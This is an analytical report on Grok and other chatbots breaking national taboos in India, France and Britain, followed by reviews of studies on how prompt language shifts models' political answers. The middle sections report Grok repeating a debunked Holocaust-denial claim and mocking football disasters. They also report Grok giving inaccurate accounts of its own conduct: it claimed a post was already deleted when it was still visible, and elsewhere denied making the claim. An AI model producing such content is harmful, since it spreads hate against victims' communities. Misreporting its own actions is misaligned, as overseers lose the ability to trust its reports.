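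Reporters Without Borders also says that tycoons close to Modi's government own much of India's large media. A chatbot that distrusted India's mainstream media would therefore give similar answers to one that trusted Reporters Without Borders, and Grok's Indian answers are consistent with both. They are evidence against Grok distrusting established authorities everywhere, because it would then have had to doubt Reporters Without Borders and V-Dem too.

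Google's chatbot Gemini caused a similar dispute in 2024. The Wire reported that it called Modi a "fascist" and that Google apologised and described its platform as unreliable. Google did not promote Gemini as "anti-woke", so a model evidently doesn't need a rebellious personality to be harsh about Modi. The comparison with Grok is loose because the two chatbots answered different questions a year apart.

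Grok also criticised the American right at the time. When Musk launched Grok 3 in February 2025, he said that it would not be "woke". Soon afterwards, its answers named Musk, President Donald Trump and Vice President J.D. Vance among the people doing the most harm to America. The Wire reports that engineers hurried to add safeguards through the system prompt, and that Grok's answers disclosed an instruction to ignore sources that accuse Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation. That is one of the few instructions to Grok known from before May, and it does not concern Indian politics.

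In early 2025 Grok criticised both Modi and Trump. This could reflect a default stance to the left of both men or irreverence towards whoever is in power, because the nationalist right governed both countries. Answers from a country with a left-wing government would help separate the two explanations. If Grok had criticised that government as freely, irreverence would be the better explanation.

One of the answers to DW does look like contradiction for its own sake. Asked whether Hinduism was under threat, Grok called the idea "pure noise from the paranoid" and claimed that communal violence had dipped by 7 per cent since 2017. Kapoor's fact check found that it had risen, and one research centre counted an 84 per cent increase in 2024 alone. A model that only repeated the government's critics would probably not have understated religious violence, since those critics hold the violence against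 the government. But official cases fell between 2017 and 2019, so Grok may have used an old figure.

Pratik Sinha, who founded the fact-checking site Alt News, suggested to the BBC that Grok lacked a filter. He said other chatbots are programmed to give a "politically correct" answer when asked whether Congress, Gandhi's party, is better than the BJP. On this account, Grok's personality led it to pick a side and be rude about it, while its default stance determined which side it picked. This explanation fits the Indian evidence best because it shows how Gemini could reach similar judgments with a different personality, and it doesn't assume that Grok had inferred what is taboo in India.

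The selection of posts probably exaggerates how one-sided Grok was, because the answers that became news were those about Modi. Sinha said right-wing users had responded with their own questions about Gandhi, and that the exchange had become competitive.

India's IT ministry seems to have been more concerned about the swearing. PTI's *Indian IT Ministry examining issue of Grok using Hindi slang, abuses* (2025) cites unnamed sources who said on 19 or 20 March that the ministry was in touch with X and would look into what caused the abusive language. The BBC reports that the ministry was also in touch with X about "controversial responses". In the Gemini dispute, by contrast, the junior IT minister had said that the answer about Modi broke Indian law, and the ministry had told platforms not to permit bias or threats to the integrity of elections. The ministry did not reply when DW wrote to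 it about Grok in April.

### A denier's question in French

Grok's French post broke a taboo on Holocaust denial that many countries share. On 17 November 2025, under a post by a convicted French Holocaust denier, a user asked Grok whether the gas chambers at Auschwitz had originally been disinfection rooms. According to *Elon Musk's Grok goes viral for reviving a long-debunked claim about Auschwitz* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025), Grok replied in French that the plans showed facilities for disinfection against typhus. It added that the traces of cyanide were too slight for repeated killings.

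This is a standard claim of Holocaust deniers, and it is false. The camp did use Zyklon B, a cyanide-based pesticide, to delouse clothing, but the SS also used it to murder people in gas chambers built for that purpose. The architectural plans show openings for the poison and lifts for moving corpses. An SS inventory of every disinfection room in the camp, dated 30 July 1943, does not list the gas chambers. The argument about cyanide traces comes largely from the discredited Leuchter Report, whose author took flawed samples from the ruins. The Auschwitz Memorial set up a website to answer deniers, and the disinfection claim is one of its fourteen topics.

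The user's leading question contained the central falsehood. A Euronews video on Dailymotion describes the account as one that spreads antisemitic claims and praises Hitler, so both the asker and the thread pointed Grok towards the answer it gave. Grok added the supporting detail about ventilation and residues, and it asserted the deniers' version of events rather than only questioning the accepted history.

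Grok also claimed that the accepted account persisted because of laws against questioning it, one-sided education and "a cultural taboo". A model might write this if it treated an instruction to be politically incorrect as a reason to look for taboos. But deniers often present themselves as breaking a taboo, so Grok could have learned that idea along with the rest of their argument.

An earlier incident makes it harder to blame only the user. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien recall that in May 2025 somebody asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok gave the correct figure of six million but then said it was sceptical of such numbers because people might have manipulated them for political ends. The question as reported contained no denial. A later post by Grok blamed an unauthorised change that had caused it to "question mainstream narratives". Grok's account of its own behaviour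 is weak evidence, but the incident suggests that general distrust of the mainstream can lead a model to doubt the Holocaust without being prompted to.

The case is weak evidence for a specifically French reference point. Holocaust denial is a crime in at least 14 EU countries, and Grok had praised Hitler in English four months earlier. The arguments Grok repeated circulate internationally, and although French law applied to the post, its content did not depend on French politics.

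### The retraction and the Paris investigation

The day after the post, Grok called the claim false in a German answer to a different prompt. It blamed a glitch and said the post had already been deleted. But according to Justice Info's *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*, an AFP report, the post was still visible on the Wednesday evening, two days after it appeared, with a million views. Elsewhere, Grok denied ever making the claim.

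Language may not explain why Grok issued a denial in French and a retraction in German, because the question, the thread and the day also differed. Newsday reports that by that Friday, Grok answered accurately when the Associated Press tested it on Auschwitz. xAI may have corrected the fault, or the reporters may have got better answers because they did not ask as deniers would. X offered no explanation with the retractions.

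French ministers, including industry minister Roland Lescure, reported the posts to the Paris prosecutor under a rule that obliges officials to flag possible crimes. They called the content "manifestly illicit". Two rights groups, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH) and SOS Racisme, filed a complaint alleging the offence of contesting crimes against humanity. In their joint statement, LDH's *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (2025), they call the episode predictable and blame X's lack of moderation and its algorithms, which they say favour hateful content. Their argument concerns what Grok was exposed to, not its personality.

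Prosecutors added the post to an existing cybercrime investigation of X and said they would examine how the AI works. On 3 February 2026 they searched X's offices in Paris. The suspected offences include denial of crimes against humanity and complicity in spreading child sexual abuse images and sexual deepfakes (Corbet, 2026, *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*). The prosecutors asked Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to attend voluntary interviews on 20 April, but neither came. Musk has called the investigation politically motivated, and X denies wrongdoing (Turki, 2026, *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X*).

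On 7 May the prosecutor's office opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge, and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino, xAI and two related companies under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). The judges can do this by summoning them or, if they don't appear, by issuing a warrant with the same effect. At the end of August, Johanna Brousse, who heads the office's cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, this time in a forthcoming book (Noude, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*, 2026). A court has yet to decide whether a chatbot's answer can make its owner guilty of denying crimes against humanity.

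### "Vulgar" posts about football clubs

In Britain, users supplied the trait themselves. In early March 2026, people on X began asking Grok for unrestrained, "vulgar" comments, some of them about football clubs. The replies about Liverpool and Manchester United referred to the Hillsborough, Heysel and Munich disasters and the recent death of the Liverpool forward Diogo Jota, according to Inside World Football's *Grok's offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned*. Another reply blamed the Glasgow club Rangers for the 1971 disaster at its stadium, Ibrox.

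Grok's insults were about two disasters that are taboo to mock in British football. Ninety-seven Liverpool supporters died as a result of the crush at Hillsborough in 1989. Police blamed the fans, and the victims' families campaigned for decades until new inquests found in 2016 that the victims had been unlawfully killed. Grok repeated the accusation against the fans. The Munich air disaster of 1958 killed 23 people, including eight Manchester United players. Rival supporters have long broken the taboo by mocking such deaths in the stands, which is known as tragedy chanting. The Premier League's *Liverpool and Man Utd unite to educate about tragedy chanting* describes a joint appeal by the managers of both clubs to end chants about Hillsborough, Heysel and Munich.

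Reports differ on whether users asked Grok to mention the disasters. Inside World Football reports that they requested vulgar posts about the two clubs, which would mean that Grok itself chose to bring up the disasters. TechRadar's *Elon Musk's Grok sparks outrage with vulgar posts about religion* likewise describes a request for a vulgar attack on Manchester United that led to an answer about Munich. But Sports Illustrated writes that anonymous users asked for posts with the explicit aim of offending fans by referring to the tragedies, which would mean that the users chose the subject.

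The request about Rangers is the best documented. According to Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*, an account with the branding of Celtic, Rangers' great rival in Glasgow, asked Grok to be vulgar about Rangers and told it "don't hold back". As Sky Sports describes it, the user specified only the club and the tone, and Grok introduced the Ibrox disaster. Insults about the team's results, players or supporters would also have met the request.

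Grok's mention of the Ibrox dead is better evidence that it can find a local taboo than anything in the Polish or Indian posts. Almost any criticism of Tusk or Modi would have touched on national politics, but a vulgar joke about a football club does not need to mention its dead. Still, Grok may not have recognised Ibrox as a taboo. It may have produced the insults that rival fans most often direct at Rangers in its training text, which would be offensive because fans chose them to offend. Either way, a fixed list of American provocations would not have included Ibrox.

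When users objected, Grok replied that the Hillsborough post did not count as hate speech under UK law because football fans are not a protected group. Prosecutors do pursue people for tragedy chanting, but when the exchange turned to those cases, Grok still argued that its own post had a "different context" because a user had requested vulgar football banter. Elliott, in *Elon Musk's Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend*, also reports that the same kind of request produced racist abuse of Islam and Hinduism. These targets were not specific to Britain, which suggests that the subject of each request largely determined which taboo Grok broke.

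The British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible" and contrary to "British values and decency". Liverpool and Manchester United complained to X. Sports Illustrated reports that X removed the posts on the Sunday, but Inside World Football found some still visible on Monday 9 March. At a foreign affairs committee hearing that day, MPs questioned Wifredo Fernández, X's head of global government affairs. He acknowledged "some unacceptable responses" and said engineers were working to prevent a repeat (Carroll, 2026, *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough*). Sky Sports noticed that some requests for "vulgar" comments were getting no reply, possibly because xAI had blocked certain wording.

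The media regulator, Ofcom, knew about the posts and can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue for breaking the Online Safety Act. It was already investigating X, but over sexualised images. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), updated on 14 October, narrows that case to X's duties on illegal content and does not mention football. A post can break a strong national taboo without clearly breaking the law, so counting illegal answers would miss some of what people in a country find most offensive.

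### One language, several taboos

Grok wrote about Hillsborough in English, the same language in which it had praised Hitler to American users and preferred Gandhi to Modi, so the language alone cannot have determined its target. Much also depended on the topic and the national debate. Naming Liverpool led Grok to draw on British arguments, just as naming Modi led it to draw on Indian ones. Countries that share a language can have different taboos, and most users in the United States would not know why a sentence about Hillsborough is so hurtful in Liverpool.

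Users in India spoke to Grok in both English and Hindi, and it criticised Modi and his party in both. The country's politics and Grok's main target stayed the same across the two languages, though this is only a partial check because the questions were not translations of each other. France and Germany speak different languages but share a taboo, so if Grok had repeated the Auschwitz claim in German, it would have offended for the same reasons and broken a similar law.

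A developer who translated one set of questions into twenty languages and compared the answers might never discover the British problem, because the English version would probably be about American politics. The developer could learn more by asking in French for a vulgar joke about Liverpool, or by asking in English for one about "football" without naming a club, to see what Grok defaults to when the user supplies only the language.

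Comparing countries can also miss differences within them. A Celtic supporter who asks Grok to be vulgar about the other club in Glasgow gets a post about Ibrox, and a Rangers supporter who makes the same request would presumably get one that hurts Celtic. The two supporters would have the same language and government and would both ask for vulgarity, differing only in which club they wanted to insult.

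## Political identities assigned in several languages

Users asked Grok different questions in every country, so its posts can't show what the language alone changed. Researchers have more control in an experiment, where they can give several models the same questionnaire in more than one language, along with the same assigned identity (a political or national identity that a prompt tells the model to adopt). However, an identity like "Peronist" specifies far more about politics than a trait like "contrarian".

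### Five models with no identity

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass Test to three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2), Mistral Large and Qwen-2.5. The test has 62 statements and places answers on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). The three economists sent each statement in a separate request so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and ran the whole test four times for every model and language.

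The model had to choose between "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree". Each answer adds or subtracts points on one axis. For example, strongly disagreeing with the first statement adds 7 points to the economic total, and strongly agreeing subtracts 2. Eighteen statements count towards the economic axis and 43 towards the social axis. The final scores are

economic score = economic total / 8 + 0.38

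social score = social total / 19.5 + 2.41

and negative scores mean left-wing on the first axis and libertarian on the second.

The main comparison used a neutral condition, which measures each model's default stance by giving it only the questionnaire's instructions. The economists assigned no political identities at this stage because the same label may suggest different things in different languages.

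All five models were left of centre on economics in all three languages, and 14 of the 15 placements were libertarian. Some models moved much more than others between languages. GPT-3.5 scored −5.7 on the economic axis in English and −0.9 in French, while Qwen-2.5 hardly moved. Spanish shifted GPT-3.5 rightward on economics but Mistral Large leftward.

These shifts changed which models looked more left-wing. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, four or five changed order between English and another language, depending on the language and axis. On the economic axis in Spanish, all four reversals involved Mistral Large, which was the least left-wing model in English and the most left-wing in Spanish. Small shifts could reverse the order because the models' English scores were so close together. On the economic axis, the average gap between two models in English was 0.58 points,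 while switching to Spanish moved a model by an average of 0.80 points, only about a tenth of the range of scores in the study.

### New translations and new wordings

An official translation may differ from the English in ways that matter politically. To check this, Levy Yeyati and colleagues used the translation program DeepL to make new Spanish and French versions, and 55 of the 62 Spanish statements differed from the official ones. They also recalculated every shift 10,000 times on random selections of the statements, to see whether it depended on just a few of them. In the original test, 13 of the 30 shifts between languages passed this check, and 12 of those 13 passed again in the same direction with the new translations. The official translations therefore can't explain most of the effect.

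Rewording the statements mattered more. The economists had DeepL translate each version into German and back, which changed the phrasing but mostly kept the meaning. GPT-3.5's 2.1-point shift to the economic right in Spanish disappeared. Four of the five models now moved clearly to the left in Spanish, whereas only Mistral Large had done so in the original test. Rewording the English statements also raised four models' economic scores by 0.9 to 2.5 points, as much as many of the differences between languages, although the researchers collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions.

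Answers to a second questionnaire, from the website IDRlabs, also differed between languages, but in a different pattern. So the finding that language matters is fairly solid, but a claim such as "Spanish makes GPT-3.5 more right-wing" depends on the wording of the test. The effect also depends on the model's version, since French moved GPT-3.5 to the economic right but GPT-5.2 to the left.

### Adding an Argentine identity

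The economists then assigned the models five identities from Argentine politics. *Same Model, Different Politics?* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026), an earlier version of the study from April, explains the labels. *Peronista* and *kirchnerista* refer to the Peronist movement and its Kirchnerist faction, which range from the centre-left to left-wing populism. A *macrista* supports the centre-right coalition of former president Mauricio Macri, and a *libertario* supports the movement of President Javier Milei. A *radical* belongs to the tradition of the centrist Radical Civic Union.

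In the later version, Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that changing the language did not shift every identity's political score by the same amount. Qwen-2.5 had no robust shift in the neutral condition, but it had one between English and Spanish under two of the five identities, and under four when French was included. Mistral Large had robust shifts in the neutral condition that did not appear once it was given an identity. A model that scores one point further right in Spanish as a neutral respondent may therefore not do so as a Peronist or a Milei supporter, so a developer cannot measure the shift once and correct for it under every identity.

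The April study, which used an older method and only English and Spanish, gives figures for each identity. On the economic axis, Mistral Large moved 1.75 points left in Spanish as a neutral respondent, 0.7 left as a Peronist, and 1.1 right as a Macri supporter. Its average shift across all six conditions was 0.1, so a reader who saw only the average would conclude that language made no difference to this model.

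Levy Yeyati and colleagues also tested whether the shifts differed between identities, and found highly statistically significant differences for every model and axis. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in April they had set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of answers, to zero. They explain in the later version that repeated runs at that setting produce nearly identical responses and should not count as independent evidence. The neutral shifts give a rough idea of how stable the figures are. Most differed by no more than about half a point between the two versions, but GPT-3.5's economic shift was 1.3 points in the April version and 2.1 in the later one.

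Identity affected the models' economic scores much more than language did. Across the six conditions in English, the standard deviation of a model's economic score ranged from about 3 points for GPT-3.5 to about 7 for GPT-4o, while no identity's score moved by more than 2.4 points between English and Spanish. On the social axis, the identities differed from each other by only about a point, about as much as the larger shifts between languages. A party label evidently conveys a great deal about economic policy in either language and less about social policy, so the identities kept their politics across languages better on economic issues than on social ones.

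### "Radical" in Buenos Aires and in English

Of the five labels, *radical* is the most likely to mislead a model in translation. In Argentina the word refers to a centrist party tradition, but in English "a radical" suggests an extremist, often on the left. If a model follows the English sense when prompted in English, its answers should be more extreme in English than in Spanish. If it plays a left-wing extremist in English, its answers should move to the economic right in Spanish.

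Subtracting each model's neutral shift leaves the change in the label's effect. The April figures for the economic axis are below. Positive numbers mean that the Spanish answers were further right than the English ones.

| Model | Neutral shift | Shift as a "radical" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +1.29 | +2.42 | +1.13 |
| GPT-4o | −0.63 | −0.63 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.38 | +0.08 | +0.46 |
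| Mistral Large | −1.75 | +1.25 | +3.00 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −0.17 | +1.33 | +1.50 |

Four of the five differences have the predicted sign. In GPT-3.5, Mistral Large and Qwen-2.5, "radical" also moved further right in Spanish than any other identity, though in Mistral Large its shift was only an eighth of a point larger than those of two others.

But the same calculation for *libertario* weakens the case. The English word "libertarian" suggests economic views similar to Milei's, so there is less reason to expect a misunderstanding, yet the average difference across the five models is 1.1 points, almost the same as the 1.2 points for "radical". Mistral Large accounts for much of both averages, because its neutral answers moved left in Spanish while its answers under most identities did not. Without Mistral Large, the averages are 0.8 for "radical" and 0.6 for *libertario*, a gap too small to interpret.

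The English prompt may also have removed the ambiguity. In April, Levy Yeyati and colleagues described the identities only as standardized system prompts. If the English one mentioned Argentina or the party, a capable model had no reason to interpret "radical" as "extremist". The figures therefore fit a misreading of "radical" but don't establish one. A direct test would compare "a radical" with "a supporter of Argentina's Radical Civic Union" in English. If the fuller label moved the English answers towards the Spanish ones, the short label was causing the problem.

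A developer can fix "radical" this way because the word has a correct Argentine meaning, which a translator who knows the country can supply. The same fix doesn't work for "contrarian" because the word doesn't refer to a political party.

### Changing the nationality or the language

A nationality is a vaguer political identity than a party affiliation. In *Navigating the Political Compass*, Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025) gave 15 models the same 62 statements, using the 50 most populous countries and their 33 official languages. One set of prompts was in English and assigned a nationality with a phrase such as "As an Italian citizen". Another was in the country's language, such as Italian, and assigned no nationality. A third combined the language and the nationality. For each statement, the researchers used the most common of up to five answers.

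They then measured how far, on average, each model's results in each condition lay from their centre. The distance was 1.24 points when only the nationality changed and 3.15 when only the language changed. In a separate comparison, switching from English to a national language while keeping the nationality the same changed the answers significantly in 56 per cent of cases. Adding a nationality to a prompt already in that language did so in 23 per cent.

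The ratio probably overstates the political effect of language. In Thai, every model that completed the test answered "strongly disagree" to every statement. Helwe and colleagues acknowledge that the machine translation may be the cause. Under the scoring rules above, those answers produce an economic score of 0.00 and a social score of −4.36, so a model that gave them without understanding the statements would still be classified as libertarian. Answering "strongly agree" to every statement gives 0.00 and +4.36, "agree" gives 0.38 and 2.41, and "disagree" gives −0.25 and −2.41.

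These exact pairs of scores appear in about 15 per cent of the completed tests in the language condition, including those of GPT-4o in Polish and Qwen2.5-72B in Polish and Amharic. The German results also look wrong. All 14 models that completed the German test scored as authoritarian, 12 of them with social scores between 3.7 and 4.7, close to the result for strongly agreeing with everything. Most of the same models were libertarian in English. A fault in translating or processing the German answer options is a more likely cause than a German corpus that makes every model authoritarian.

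Where the test seems to have worked, assigning a nationality can shift the model's answers more than changing the language, though language usually has the larger effect. GPT-4o moved about 0.7 points when the prompt changed from English to Spanish, but about 1.5 points when the prompt stayed in English and called the model an Argentinian citizen. In French, language had the larger effect, with a shift of 2.6 points compared with 1.8 for French nationality.

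The two Koreas share a language but have very different political systems. GPT-4o's answers as a citizen of each country differed mainly on authoritarianism in English and on economics in Korean. In English, it scored 3.3 on the social axis as a "North Korean citizen" and −3.1 as a South Korean, with higher scores being more authoritarian, while the two were only a point apart on economics. In Korean, the social gap shrank to about one point and the economic gap grew to 5.6, with the North Korean further left. Gemma-2 27B, a Google model, showed the same pattern.

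That is a change in what an identity implies, and a constant shift between languages could not produce it. The change may reflect how English and Korean texts describe the North, or how the machine translation phrased the nationality. The results for each condition come from one set of answers, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone draws strong conclusions from it.

### Describing a speaker or using the language

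In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) told eight models in English to suppose they were, for instance, "a French speaking person", and compared the results with those from a questionnaire in French. They did the same for German, Italian, Polish, Czech and Spanish. The models could answer only "agree" or "disagree", and the researchers scored the answers on a scale from −1 to 1. They call the effect of the description an explicit stereotype and the effect of the questionnaire's language an implicit one.

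Describing Gemini-2.0-flash as a French speaker changed almost nothing, but asking the questions in French moved it 0.24 to the right and 0.22 towards authoritarian positions. Describing GPT-4.1-mini as a Czech speaker moved it 0.26 to the right on economics, and asking the questions in Czech moved it 0.49. It still remained left of centre because it had started at −0.83.

Löhr and colleagues conclude that implicit stereotypes are stronger than explicit ones. Their economic figures support this only moderately. The language had the larger effect in 28 of the 48 combinations of model and language, the description in 16, and the two tied in four. For Meta's Llama-4, the English description had the larger effect in five of the six languages. Many of the differences are small, and the study doesn't report how much the scores vary when the same test is repeated.

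A developer without a Czech speaker could try to predict how a model will behave with Czech users by telling it in English to imagine one. This is easy to do, but for Gemini-2.0-flash-lite it predicted the wrong direction on the social axis, because the description made the model more libertarian while the Czech questions made it more authoritarian.

### From an identity to a trait

None of these experiments gave a model a trait such as contrarianism or irreverence, so their implications for personality instructions have to be inferred. Models assigned a party mostly kept the same economic position in English and Spanish, while in most models an assigned nationality affected the answers less than the language did. A nationality specifies much less about politics than a party does, which suggests that language affects the answers more when the label specifies less. If so, a trait that specifies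 no political position should leave the answers more dependent on language than either label does. But the answers could depend less on language if the model treats the trait as a fixed list of American opinions.

The Argentine identities also tie the model to one country. A Peronist takes part in Argentine politics whether the prompt is in Spanish or French, so changing the prompt's language does not change the national debate. An instruction in Spanish to be contrarian does not specify whether the consensus to oppose is that of Argentina, Mexico or Spain, so an experiment on re-anchoring would have to vary the country too.

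Researchers would also need a different questionnaire. A model told to be contrarian might disagree with all 62 statements, and the Political Compass Test would then classify it as libertarian in every language, whatever local consensus it had inferred. Researchers could avoid this by pairing each statement with its opposite, because a model that was only contradicting the questioner would reject both statements instead of agreeing with one, as a model with a position would.

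## How far opinions move with language when no trait is set

To measure a trait's effect in any language, researchers have to compare the model's answers with its default stance in that language. They disagree about how much default stances differ between languages. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) found that the prompting language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in political writing as the choice of model. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) found hardly any differences between five languages. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things.

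### Placing neutral passages between two arguments

Amayuelas and colleagues had 11 models from nine developers write passages rather than answer a questionnaire. The models wrote roughly 74,000 passages in 16 languages on 14 topics, ranging from democracy and immigration to public transport. On each topic in each language, each model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. The prompts assigned no trait or identity.

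One English prompt was "Write a news article about climate change focusing on mitigation, supporting environmental policies." The researchers replaced "supporting" with a word such as "opposing" to get a passage against those policies, or "regarding" to get a neutral one. They also varied the genre and the aspect of the topic, so all 30 passages came from different prompts.

The model's own arguments then served as the two ends of a scale. An embedding program turned each passage into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to passages with similar content. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the ten passages in favour from the ten against, using only what one model had written in one language on one topic. They then ran the classifier on the ten neutral passages from the same set and gave each a score:

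score = 2p − 1

Here p is the classifier's probability that the passage argues in favour. A passage judged equally likely to argue for or against has p = 0.5 and scores 0, while one with p = 0.8 scores +0.6 and one with p = 0.1 scores −0.8. The researchers repeated the scoring with three embedding programs, put the scores on a common scale and averaged them. They call the average for the ten neutral passages the neutral point.

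With this method, nobody has to decide where the political centre lies. The classifier compares a neutral Greek article about immigration only with the arguments that the same model wrote in Greek. But a neutral point doesn't show whether an article is left-wing or right-wing. It can also move when the arguments at the ends of the scale change. If a model argues less forcefully against immigration in Thai than in German, the same neutral article could get a different score in each language. If a model leans the same way in all three kinds of passage, the lean may cancel out.

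Three people rated some of the passages in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian without seeing the scores. For single passages, the correlation between the scores and a person's ratings was only 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between the two people who rated the English ones. For averages by topic, it rose to between 0.51 and 0.77. This makes the method reasonable for comparing averages but poor for judging a single article.

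### Language matters mainly in combination with topic

Amayuelas and colleagues divided the variation in the neutral passages' scores among its possible sources:

| Source | Share of all variation |
|---|---|
| Differences between the ten passages of one model, language and topic | 88.0% |
| Topic | 3.1% |
| Language, with the same effect on every topic | 1.0% |
| Language, with a different effect on each topic | 6.4% |
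| Everything that involves the choice of model | 1.4% |

The last four rows show the systematic variation, which makes up only 12 per cent of the total. Language accounts for 62 per cent of that part, topic for 26 per cent and model choice for 12 per cent. Language therefore accounts for about 7 per cent of all the variation between passages.

Most of the remaining 88 per cent comes from the wording of the request. When the researchers set the temperature to zero for five models, to remove nearly all randomness, the share barely fell. Averaging over ten prompts reduces this noise to about 9 per cent of the original variation, which is still roughly as large as the effect of language on a single model. So asking one model about one topic in two languages gives only a rough idea of the difference, even with ten differently worded prompts in each language.

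The effect of language depended heavily on the topic. The figures below are averages over the 11 models. A positive number means neutral passages in that language were closer to the case in favour than the 16-language average. One unit is roughly a standard deviation of the scores.

| Topic | Arabic | English | Hindi | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | +0.71 | +0.52 | +0.04 | −0.96 | −0.31 |
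| Gender | +0.30 | +0.23 | −0.57 | −0.40 | −0.47 |
| Immigration | +0.43 | −0.45 | +0.08 | −0.18 | −0.30 |
| Nationalism | +0.29 | −0.46 | +0.34 | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| Healthcare | −0.13 | −0.70 | +0.17 | +0.22 | −0.21 |
| AI regulation | −0.11 | +0.01 | −0.40 | +0.49 | −0.44 |

English ranges from −0.70 on healthcare to +0.52 on democracy, but its average over all 14 topics is close to zero, so a developer who looked only at the average would see nothing to correct. Thai comes closest to a constant lean. Its neutral passages are nearer to the case against than to the case for on 12 of the 14 topics. Those 12 include both immigration and nationalism, so the lean is not consistently left-wing or right-wing.

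Some of the positions are also barely political. The healthcare position is "medical services", which few people oppose. An English article that focuses on the cost of treatment might score as "against" medical services without taking a side that voters would recognise.

The researchers expected language to matter more for topics that involve values than for technical ones, but the difference was small and not statistically significant. Language had the largest effects on opinions about democracy and gender, and the smallest on opinions about renewable energy. The researchers also compared the neutral points with public answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, on 11 topics and found no significant correlation. With only 16 languages, the test could have missed a moderate correlation, but the results give developers no basis for assuming that a model writing in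 Japanese leans the way Japanese people do.

The pattern was similar across models. The researchers predicted each model's results for every language and topic from the average of the other ten models. The mean correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.61, and they estimate that it would be about 0.9 without the noise from using only ten passages. xAI's Grok 4 Fast was typical, with language explaining 9.5 per cent of the variation in its scores. The range ran from 5.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 12.6 per cent for Solar Pro 3, a South Korean model. So when Grok's neutral articles differ between Turkish and English, much of the difference probably also appears in its competitors' articles.

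### One translation for every model

The models may be similar simply because they all received the same translated prompts. The researchers built the prompts from short English phrases and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 translate each phrase once into each of the other 15 languages, for 1,770 translations in all. If its translation of "regarding" sounds slightly critical in Thai, all 11 models may have written slightly more critical articles in Thai. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a language from the effect of the particular translation used.

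In an automated check, other models rated 88.9 per cent of the translations fully equivalent to the English. The translations were weakest on words that set the stance, such as "supporting" and "regarding". The models flagged 29 out of 225 of these words for a possible problem with their positive or negative sense, and human reviewers have not yet decided which are wrong.

The researchers also estimated how much such words matter by comparing neutral passages whose prompts used different synonyms in the same language. Changing the synonym moved the score by 0.163 units, changing the language by 0.284, and changing the model by 0.085. They argue that translation could explain the language effect only if a new translation mattered substantially more than a synonym. It might, because a new translation could change every phrase in the prompt, and the synonym test changed only one.

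### Five Western languages

Weeber and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting advice applications, websites that compare a voter's opinions with those of parties. The statements were available in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The researchers first tested whether 15 models gave stable answers when the wording changed, and kept only the six that passed at least half of the tests. The six included OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B and a Microsoft model with about 3 billion parameters.

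Averaged over all the statements, the models' opinions in each of the other four languages did not differ significantly from those in English. The models supported environmental protection somewhat more in German, Spanish and Italian. Taken separately, only three of the six models differed significantly between languages, and only on the environment and the welfare state. In surveys, by contrast, the public's average political position differs considerably between European countries.

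A model that gives similar answers across languages could still have a separate set of opinions for each language, and these might just happen to agree. To test this, Weeber and colleagues trained two of the models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, to take more left-wing or more right-wing positions. They rewarded the models for responding to statements from the manifestos of English-language parties as a left-wing or right-wing person would. All of the training text was in English, so if the models had separate opinions for each language, only their English answers should have changed.

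The answers moved by similar amounts in all five languages. The shift was larger for right-wing training because the models had started out left of centre. Almost the only significant difference between languages was in Llama's answers on the welfare state after right-wing training. When the researchers asked the trained models for written summaries instead of yes-or-no answers, the left-trained versions were again the most left-wing and the right-trained versions the least.

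This result suggests that if English training gives a model a political position, the model will take that position in other Western languages too. That matters for personality training, which developers often do with English text. But the manifestos specified which policies to support, and training a model to be contrarian doesn't. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether contrarian training in English would carry political positions into other languages or only the habit of disagreeing.

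### Swiss ballots in four languages

Switzerland allows a cleaner comparison because its government publishes the same explanation of each referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 federal votes held between March 2021 and March 2026 and told them to answer only yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98 per cent of the time in German, so the comparison covers the other eight.

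| Model | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh | Same answer in all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
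| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

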